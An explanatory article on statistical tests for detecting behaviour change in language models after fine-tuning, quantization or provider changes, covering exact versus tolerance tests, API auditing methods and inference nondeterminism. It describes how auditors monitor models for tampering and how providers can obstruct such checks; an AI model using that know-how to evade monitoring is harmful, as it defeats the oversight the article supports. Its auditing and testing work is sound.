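# Testing an AI model for behaviour change with zero or nonzero tolerance

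## What is compared when a model is tested for behaviour change?

Testing for behaviour change means comparing an AI model with an earlier version of itself to decide whether what evaluators learned about the earlier version still holds. Before a language model goes into use, its developer or an outside body normally runs a large set of evaluations, including benchmarks, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and measurements of bias. The results describe the model at that time, but its owners keep changing it. They train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), store its numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantization), rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), or move it to different software and different chips. The version that was evaluated is the baseline model, and the version produced by any of these changes is the updated model.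 Repeating the whole evaluation after every change is slow and expensive, so a cheaper comparison is useful if it can show when a full evaluation is due.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe two settings for such a comparison in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. In the internal audit, a company keeps fine-tuning a model that has passed its safety and performance evaluations, to make it better at certain tasks. The development team wants to know about any drastic change in behaviour, especially in areas the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. In the external audit, a regulator has certified a model and worries that later updates or deliberate tampering will change its behaviour. The regulator can use the model only through an API, which lets it send prompts and receive replies but not inspect the model itself. Richter and colleagues suggest that the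 company might accept a fair amount of change, while the regulator might accept little or none.

There is evidence for both worries. For the internal case, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, then sent it harmful requests. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. They detected no change in English. The Korean figure rose about as much when they left the Korean examples out of the training data, so a developer who looked only at the training data would have had no reason to test Korean. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) provides a template for safety documentation which states that a model's safety properties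 belong to one specific release, and that whoever fine-tunes or redistributes the model must evaluate it again. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this kind of drift, also relies on the developer who did the fine-tuning to measure it.

The regulator's case is harder to document, because an outsider seldom learns what happened. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 commercial model endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, which remain unconfirmed. When the researchers wrote to providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The paper also lists three changes that did become public, all incidents in 2025 in which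 the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

Whether a model "has changed" depends on what one compares, and researchers have compared at least three things: the weights, the outputs, and the outputs' scores.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines change detection as deciding whether the weights are the same at two different times. Anyone who has both weight files can check this by comparing them byte for byte. The result is rarely informative, because almost any further training changes almost everything. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared base models with the versions that their makers had trained further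 to follow instructions. Only 2 of the 339 arrays of numbers in Qwen2.5-7B were identical in both versions, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B were. Most of the changes were small, and comparing the files does not show which ones matter to a user.

A different requirement is that the two models have identical outputs. A language model usually draws its reply at random from many possible ones, so this means that, for every prompt, each possible reply has the same probability under both models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, call the two distributions of replies P and Q and test whether P = Q. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had published.

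Two models with different weights can produce identical outputs. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them and rearranging their outgoing connections to match doesn't change the function the network computes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most studied of several such redundancies. Wang randomly shuffled the 8,960 internal neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's output changed by at most about 0.00001, which is rounding error, but a standard measure of similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-trained version fell from 1.000 to 0.002. By the definition in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, the shuffled model has changed, even though no user could notice a difference beyond rounding.

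Identical weights also do not guarantee identical outputs. The weights run on an inference engine, the software that carries out the arithmetic, and engines differ in their shortcuts, rounding and default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware fixed and changed only the engine. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a test of school mathematics ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, and its susceptibility to prompts designed to break its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points. A regulator who received a certificate that the weights were unchanged would therefore still not know whether the certified behaviour was intact. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate changes of model from changes of software or hardware, because any systematic difference in the output can matter to a user.

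Identical scores are the loosest of these requirements. The tester scores every reply on one property, such as toxicity, and compares only the scores. If an update makes a model answer in bullet points, nearly every reply will differ from the baseline model's, but the share of toxic replies may be exactly the same. Gao and colleagues make the same point about programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. If the tester records only pass or fail, the measured distance between two models can be zero even though P and Q differ. Similarly, Pape and colleagues found that two engines often disagreed on individual answers considerably more than their total scores differed, because newly wrong and newly right answers partly cancelled out.

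Identical outputs do imply identical scores, provided that the prompts and the scoring method stay the same. A tester who compares scores instead of outputs, as Richter and colleagues do, can detect changes only in the chosen property, but the measurement is not affected by unrelated changes such as added bullet points.

### From replies to a distance

The tester draws prompts from a prompt set, and both models answer them. A scoring function then gives each reply a behaviour score between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool made by the company Jigsaw, whose score can be read as the fraction of readers who would find the text toxic. A model's behaviour distribution is the distribution of its scores over the whole prompt set. In their notation, this is the distribution of B(X, M(X)), where X is a prompt, M(X) is the model's reply and B is the scoring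 function. The behaviour distribution depends on the prompt set and scoring function as well as the model, so a comparison that shows a large change can show none when either is chosen differently.

In the fine-tuning experiment of Nikkumbh and colleagues, the measured shift depended on both the prompts and the scoring. It was 12.7 percentage points with Korean prompts, but only 0.9 with the same requests in English, which they could not distinguish from zero. To check the scoring, they had three native speakers from outside the team read Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. Each found that unsafe answers had become more common, but by only about 40% to 75% of the rise the classifier measured. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably reacting in part to a change of style.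 A statistical test on the classifier's verdicts would have correctly detected a change in the scores but overstated the rise in unsafe answers.

Comparing whole distributions can reveal differences in behaviour that comparing averages would miss. Richter and colleagues show this with a constructed case in which one model's behaviour follows a bell curve and another's follows a Poisson distribution (a lopsided distribution over the whole numbers from zero up). Both distributions have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and any value below zero counts as unsafe. About a sixth of the bell curve lies below zero and none of the Poisson distribution does, so the first model is frequently unsafe even though the two have the same mean and standard deviation.

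The tester needs a single number, the distance D, for how far apart two behaviour distributions are. There are many distances to choose from, and their units differ, so 0.005 on one scale is not the same allowance as 0.005 on another. Some distances can be zero between distributions that differ slightly. The total variation distance is simple to define and is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

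The total variation distance is even simpler when the score is yes or no, as in the following example, which is used throughout. A reply scores 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it is not. The baseline model gives toxic replies to 2.0% of the prompts, update A to 2.1%, and update B to 4.0%. The only events worth comparing are "toxic" and "not toxic". Between the baseline and update B, their probabilities differ by 0.040 − 0.020 = 0.020 and 0.980 − 0.960 = 0.020. These two differences are always equal for yes/no scores, so the total variation distance is the absolute difference between the two toxic rates, which is 0.02 for update B and 0.001 for update A. The distance does not show the direction of the change, so an update that cut the toxic rate from 2.0% to zero would be as far from the baseline as update B is.

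### The two questions

The tester can now ask whether the behaviour has moved at all, which in symbols is a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: D = 0 against H₁: D > 0

Or the tester can ask whether it has moved by more than some stated amount, the tolerance ε:

H₀: D ≤ ε against H₁: D > ε

H₀ is the null hypothesis, the statement we keep unless the data make it hard to believe, and an alarm means rejecting it in favour of H₁. A test of the first pair is an exact test, and a test of the second, with ε above zero, is a tolerance test. Distances can't be negative, so setting ε to zero turns the second pair into the first. Richter and colleagues use one procedure for both, a betting scheme in which evidence of excessive change accumulates like a gambler's winnings.

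Suppose that in the example half a percentage point either way makes no difference to anyone, so that ε = 0.005 and any toxic rate from 1.5% to 2.5% is acceptable. Update A is then a harmless update, and the two tests ought to treat it differently:

| | Toxic replies | Distance from baseline | Exact test (ε = 0) | Tolerance test (ε = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 2.1% | 0.001 | should flag | should pass |
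| Update B | 4.0% | 0.02 | should flag | should flag |

D is a distance between the true distributions, but the tester has only a sample of replies, so can't simply subtract one true rate from the other. A thousand replies from the baseline model contain 20 toxic ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so two runs of the same model could easily produce 16 and 25 toxic replies. The tester therefore needs a statistical test, and terms for the errors it can make.

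The false alarm rate, α, is the highest probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Testers fix it in advance, very often at 0.05. In an exact test, the null hypothesis covers only the case of no difference. In a tolerance test, it covers every distance from zero up to ε, and the probability of an alarm must stay at or below α for all of them. With ε = 0.005, that includes an update with a toxic rate of exactly 2.5%. Power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false, and it depends on how far the true distance is above the tolerance. With the same ε, an update at 2.6% is very hard to distinguish from one at the permitted 2.5%, while update B is much easier to distinguish.

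Many tests report their result as a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below α. Suppose the baseline model and update B each answer 1,000 prompts and give 20 and 40 toxic replies respectively, which are their expected numbers. For the null hypothesis D = 0, the p-value is then about 0.009, and the exact test raises an alarm. For the baseline and update A, the expected numbers are 20 and 21, and the p-value is about 0.9. The exact test raises no alarm, although update A has changed and a large enough sample would reveal it. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that two models are the same. Nikkumbh and colleagues write, in defining their own terms, that "not detected does not mean absent". To show that a shift is small, the tester has to take as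 the null hypothesis that the shift is too large, and then reject it using the data. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

The choice between the two questions also determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose a test on a very large sample raises an alarm for update A. If the test is exact, the alarm is correct, since 0.001 is more than zero, and it counts towards the test's power. If the tolerance is 0.005, the same alarm is a false alarm.

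## How do tests with zero tolerance work, and how small a change can they find?

An exact test needs a test statistic, which is a number that tends to grow when two models differ, and a way to know how large that number gets by chance when the models are the same. The statistics a tester can use depend on what the API returns. All of the tests below compare outputs, not behaviour scores, so a change in punctuation alone can trigger an alarm.

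### Comparing whole replies

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, is for a user who can only send prompts and read text. The user collects replies from the endpoint and from a reference, which can be the published weights run on the user's own machine or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Counting how often each reply occurs in the two samples is little use for long replies, because they almost never repeat. Llama 3 picks each token (a short word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 128,256, so even two samples from the same model may have no 50-token reply in common.

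The test therefore measures how similar replies are instead of whether they coincide. A function that gives the similarity of two replies is a kernel, written k(y, y′). The Hamming kernel lines the replies up and counts the positions at which they have the same token, so "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. The distance between the two models is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(y′₁, y′₂)] − 2 E[k(y, y′)]

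The first term is the average similarity between two replies from P, the second between two replies from Q, and the third between one reply from P and one from Q. The tester compares only replies to the same prompt, then averages over prompts. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the updated model words its answers differently, replies from one model usually resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's, and the MMD is positive.

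The Hamming kernel cannot detect some changes, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" and another answers "red blue" or "blue red", each with equal frequency. The two models never give the same reply, but each colour has a probability of one half at each position in both, so the MMD is exactly zero. Other kernels can detect these changes but need many more replies. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest replies to find each kind of change except rounding from 32 to 16 bits.

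A permutation test shows how large an MMD to expect by chance. The tester pools the replies from both models, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the MMD between those groups. After many repeats, the p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. If the models are the same, it makes no difference which one produced a reply, so the original split should look like any other. A tester with unlimited access to the reference model can instead compute the MMD between fresh pairs of samples from it. Gao and colleagues did this in their main simulations because shuffling can make the test somewhat less powerful.

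With 25 Wikipedia prompts, ten replies to each and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The power varied widely. The test always detected 8-bit weights in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but it detected them in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the power was above 50%, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

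For their audit of 31 commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues had to decide what counted as unmodified, since a provider may reasonably run a model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. They compared each endpoint with both versions and flagged it only if both p-values were below 0.01. The 11 flagged endpoints included all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. (Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

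The MMD also measures the size of a deviation, which a p-value does not. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the published weights was 0.03, the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model. Some endpoints deviated more than if they had switched to another model. But a large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

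### Comparing the probabilities of one token

One reply gives little information about the distribution it came from. But before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the largest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found this option on 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Their method, log probability tracking, sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output with its log probabilities.

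If the provider's hardware always gave the same result, the tester could simply check whether two lists of numbers were identical. In practice, the values fluctuate from one request to the next. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers up, and so the rounding. The tester therefore repeats the request N times for each model and averages. An API lists only the most probable tokens, so a token may be missing from some lists. The method then assigns it the lowest value in that list, because its true value can't be higher. If ā⁽¹⁾ᵢ and ā⁽²⁾ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i under the two models, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared, the statistic is the average absolute difference:

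S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā⁽¹⁾ᵢ − ā⁽²⁾ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 under the baseline model, and −0.52, −1.15 and −2.95 under the updated model. Then S = (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.04. A permutation test checks whether 0.04 is larger than the usual fluctuation. The probability of the first token has fallen from about 60.7% to 59.5%. A tester who could see only which token the model picked would need more than 20,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting this change.

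One output token from an unrelated prompt is usually enough to detect a change, because most modifications alter all the weights and so affect every prompt slightly. In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. But a provider that shortened replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop could leave the first token unchanged. Providers can also obstruct the method by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

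### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method for them called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the output tokens. It gains its sensitivity from the choice of prompt and temperature. A model gives each token a score z, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

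pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen and their scores differ by Δ, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)) at temperature T. Suppose the two are exactly tied and an update to the model opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leader's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the tester would need roughly 600,000 replies from each model to have a good chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. The prompt then almost always produces the same answer instead of two answers equally often, so a handful of replies will show the change.

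On an ordinary prompt, the same low temperature hides the change. If one token leads by 2 before the update and by 2.01 afterwards, the model picks it practically every time in both cases. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* contains a proof of this contrast for small changes to the weights. The power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens reduces to

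SNR² = g² p(1 − p) / T²

where g is the rate at which the change in weights moves the gap between the two scores, and p is the probability of the leading token. In a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/T), which is faster than T² shrinks, and the ratio falls to zero.

Prompts with such a tie are called border inputs. In theory, two scores should never be exactly equal, but computers round them, and fluctuations from batching can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that receive more than one answer. The researchers tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. More prompts and extra effort with reasoning models raised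 this to 78%. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the tester has to search separately for each model.

The tester then collects reference answers to each border input (50 in the experiments) and later compares new answers with them. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token occurs in one sample and never in the other. This rule almost never misses a broken tie, because the 50 reference answers contain both tokens and the new ones only one. Its weakness is that it raises false alarms when there are few new answers. If the model is unchanged and two tokens are tied, three new answers are all the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With ten answers, the probability is about 0.2%. The laboratory comparison used a graded version of the rule, with five border inputs and three new answers to each. The test statistic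 was the total variation distance between old and new answers, averaged over the prompts.

### The smallest changes found in the laboratory

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare such methods on changes of graded size. It turns a model into 58 variants. Some come from fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, each on a single conversation and with a very low learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights). Others come from deleting weights, from about one in a thousand up to all of them, or from adding random noise to the weights. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They compared each variant with its original model 1,000 times, and each original model with itself 1,000 times.

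They summarised the results as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real changes detected against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a random comparison with a changed model gives a higher test statistic than a random comparison with an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The share of changes a test finds depends on the false alarm rate the tester chooses, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that the test finds 90% of changes.

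| Method | What the tester compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The MMLU test used the abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge. The researchers compared accuracy question by question, so gains on one question could not cancel losses on another. The costs are for sampling every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking is about 2,400 times cheaper than the MMLU test, but the experiment does not establish that it is more accurate, because the intervals for the two methods overlap a great deal.

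The methods differ more clearly in the smallest change they can find. Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of as few as one weight in 1,024, where "reliably" means with an AUC of 0.9. The smallest removal that the MMLU test reliably detected was one weight in 16, and for Model Equality Testing it was half the weights.

The evaluation of B3IT used a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, slightly below log probability tracking, at $2.2 a year. The two methods differ in price because they collect different numbers of replies. One reply an hour to a one-letter prompt costs about $0.14 a year, and B3IT collected fifteen an hour. The next best method without log probabilities at B3IT's price was Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, with an AUC of 0.61. Its AUC reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was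 0.87 for models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

All of the methods had difficulty with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers, which are used to compute a correction to some of the weight matrices. The correction has low rank, so it can change a matrix in only a few independent directions, eight in this experiment. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how little LoRA changes the weights. In a model with half a billion parameters, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by a total distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one step of LoRA moved them by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. LoRA needed 256 steps to move the weights as far as one ordinary step.

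The researchers argue mathematically that a low-rank correction can at best reproduce the largest components of the full update, so it must be smaller overall. The measurements fit this argument, but the researchers did not test whether LoRA changes are still harder to find when the weights have moved equally far. They also used the same low learning rate for both methods. Developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA, so LoRA updates in practice may be easier to detect than the ones they tested.

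### What newer tests add

The tests described so far compare two samples once, while monitoring means repeating the comparison indefinitely. Anyone who runs a test every hour with a false alarm rate of 5% should expect about one false alarm a day. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) deal with this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. The tester can accumulate e-values, look at the total after every new sample and stop at any time. The betting scheme of Richter and colleagues belongs to the same family of methods.

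Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the first tokens of the replies. It uses the same prompts every time and for every endpoint, so the tester never has to search for new ones, as B3IT may require after each change. To test the system, Leshin and colleagues monitored a model on their own server and, in separate runs, replaced it with a model from another family or a newer version, switched the inference engine, reduced the precision to 8 bits or lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Stability Monitor raised no false alarms and detected every change in the next hourly sample, except the temperature change, which took 18 samples.

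Other researchers avoid long, unrepeatable replies by making the model choose from a short list. The tester can then count the answers without needing a kernel that has blind spots. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask for a letter, a number or a colour. An audit with five such prompts and 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and it detected most substitutions among 16 current models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, record which tool a model calls when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs. With 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. Replacing a whole model is a much bigger change than those in TinyChange.

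A tester who has a trusted copy of the model can also remove most of the randomness. Software picks tokens with pseudo-random numbers, which are determined by a starting value called the seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs the trusted copy with the provider's seed and checks whether it picks the same tokens. If the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, the method measures how close the trusted copy came to picking the provider's token. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. A tester still can't require identical text. The paper cites an experiment in which one model, queried 1,000 times with the same input and no random sampling, produced 80 different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold using a pool of hardware and software that they consider acceptable.

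A regulator might prefer to identify which known version of a model is running and look up its evaluation results. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) built a database of 237 configurations of 25 models, differing in temperature, system prompt, precision and whether someone had removed the safety training. They ask the model for a random sequence of two symbols, which models produce with characteristic biases. From 32 requests, the method picked the right configuration 77% of the time. It did much worse on configurations missing from the database, recognising only 41% of them as new. When it reported a new configuration, it was right only 23% of the time. This matters for detecting updates, because the regulator will often never have seen the updated model before.

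These papers differ on which changes should trigger an alarm. Richardeau and colleagues want to detect a changed system prompt, since it can make a safe model harmful. Wang and colleagues want to know whether the provider is running the promised model, so they count an alarm caused by an added system prompt as false. By that standard, their test had a false alarm rate of 7%, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for RUT, which tests how each reply ranks among replies from a local copy. But most of those alarms were correct if the aim is to test whether P = Q exactly.

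*API-TAIL* (2026) abandons strict equality. It accepts 16 to 19 versions of the reference model, compared with the two that Gao and colleagues accepted. These versions differ in temperature, system prompt, precision and penalty for repeated words, and the test raises an alarm only if none of them could plausibly explain the replies. (*KBF* (2026) has a similar aim and uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.) The tester runs the promised model locally and measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from that model. The tester then adjusts the assumed temperature until the replies as a group look typical, and counts those that are still far too surprising. The threshold for that count is high enough to keep false alarms at or below 5% for every accepted version.

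A test that accepts more versions has less power to detect changes. In a simulation, a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with a cheaper or older model, and the tester could send 200 requests. When the thresholds of Model Equality Testing and RUT were set in the same permissive way, neither test ever detected the substitution. *API-TAIL* detected it in 33% to 100% of simulated audits for the main substitutes in the study, depending on the model and settings. Its power was zero when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings.

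## Why do exact tests flag harmless updates, and when is that wanted?

An exact test accepts only a distance of zero, and hardly any update leaves the distance at exactly zero. The toxic rate in the running example is an average over every prompt in the set and every reply the model might give. Further training changes nearly all of a model's weights, and therefore nearly all of the probabilities behind this average, if only slightly. The rate would stay the same only if these changes cancelled out exactly. An exact test will therefore flag almost any update once the tester has collected enough replies, unless the test cannot detect that particular difference, as is the case for some differences with the Hamming kernel.

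### Enough data makes any difference significant

Researchers in other fields had this problem long before language models. The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, calls the hypothesis of exactly no difference the "nil hypothesis" and argues that it is always false. Cohen quotes the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons* (1991) that the effects of two treatments always differ "for some decimal place". As evidence, Cohen describes an unpublished study in which Paul Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, such as birth order, religious preference and whether they liked school. All 105 pairs had a statistically significant relationship, and 96% of the p-values were below 0.000001.

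How much data is enough depends on the size of the difference. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, describes a planning rule from clinical trials: choose the sample size so that the difference to be detected is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical error in the measured difference. The 2.8 has two parts. In a two-sided test at the 5% level (one that reacts to both rises and falls), the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A further 0.84 makes it do so 80% of the time. For two toxic rates p₁ and p₂, the number of replies needed from each model is

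n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For update B, the number of replies needed is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.0004, or about 1,140. For update A, it is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0206)/0.000001, or about 315,000. A tester collecting 1,000 replies a day would need more than ten months to get that many, but a company testing its own model could collect them much faster. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the replies needed, and a test with a large enough sample can detect any difference, however small.

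Suppose the tester collects exactly these numbers of replies, and the measured rates happen to equal the true ones:

| | Measured difference | Replies per model | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update B | 2.0 points | 1,140 | 0.005 | 0.6 to 3.4 points |
| Update A | 0.1 points | 315,000 | 0.005 | 0.03 to 0.17 points |

The two updates have the same p-value, although one change is twenty times as large as the other. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence that a difference exists, which can come from a large difference or a large sample. The American Statistical Association warned in *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that "any effect, no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value". The confidence interval, which gives the range of differences compatible with the data, does distinguish the two updates.

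With small samples, an exact test can make the opposite error and miss a real change. In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (1990), Cohen notes that a comparison of two groups of 30 people has only a 47% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 100 replies from each model, an exact test would flag update B only about 10% of the time. Whether the test flags an update therefore depends on how many replies the tester collects as well as on the update itself.

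Methods that compare tokens or their probabilities need far fewer replies to raise an alarm. In the laboratory, log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation, using ten one-token replies from each model. A user would probably have no reason to care about such an update. A tester using this method will learn of harmless updates almost immediately, rather than after hundreds of thousands of replies.

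Hodges and Lehmann proposed a remedy in 1954. *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* distinguishes statistical significance from material significance and modifies several standard tests to look for material significance. One of these tests has the null hypothesis that two averages differ by no more than a stated amount, so it is a tolerance test with that amount as ε. Tukey kept the null hypothesis of zero difference but used its rejection to learn the direction of the difference. The blog Replication Index explains his reasoning in *Tukey 1991 explains Null-Hypothesis Testing in 8 Paragraphs*: we already knew there was a difference, so its direction is the useful result. For a model, the tester would learn whether the toxic rate had gone up or down, which the total variation distance does not show.

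Cohen's argument needs one correction for computer programs. Cohen allowed that the nil hypothesis could be true "in the bowels of a computer processor running a Monte Carlo study", which is a simulation driven by random numbers. A language model that draws its replies at random is very close to that. If nobody has changed the weights, software or hardware, the two distributions of replies can be exactly equal, which is hardly ever true of two groups of people. A regulator who doesn't know whether a provider has changed anything can therefore learn something from an exact test, but a developer who has just fine-tuned a model already knows that it has changed. Cohen quotes the statistician Joseph Berkson, who wrote in 1938 that it is "no test at all" if we know the result in advance.

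### The same weights can give different outputs

The rounding differences that make log probabilities fluctuate can also change a model's replies, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how these differences arise. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in different orders.

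Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying order of additions to batch size. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so a user who sends the same request at a busy time and at a quiet one may get different probabilities from the same weights. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because a chip's parallel threads finish at unpredictable times, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it because when its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

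Differences in rounding can change whole answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems it was about 1 point, so much of the larger figure probably reflects how few problems AIME has. The answers diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on the larger set.

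Engineers can also remove the effect of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, the 1,000 identical requests that had earlier produced 80 different outputs all produced the same one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5%, and describes another project, LLM-42, that checks and repeats only the requests for which someone needs a repeatable answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a repeatable mode for the inference engine SGLang. Even so, Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give different results on another chip or software version.

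An exact test on outputs can flag a new chip or a busier server, and some such changes do harm users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What monitoring of live models found

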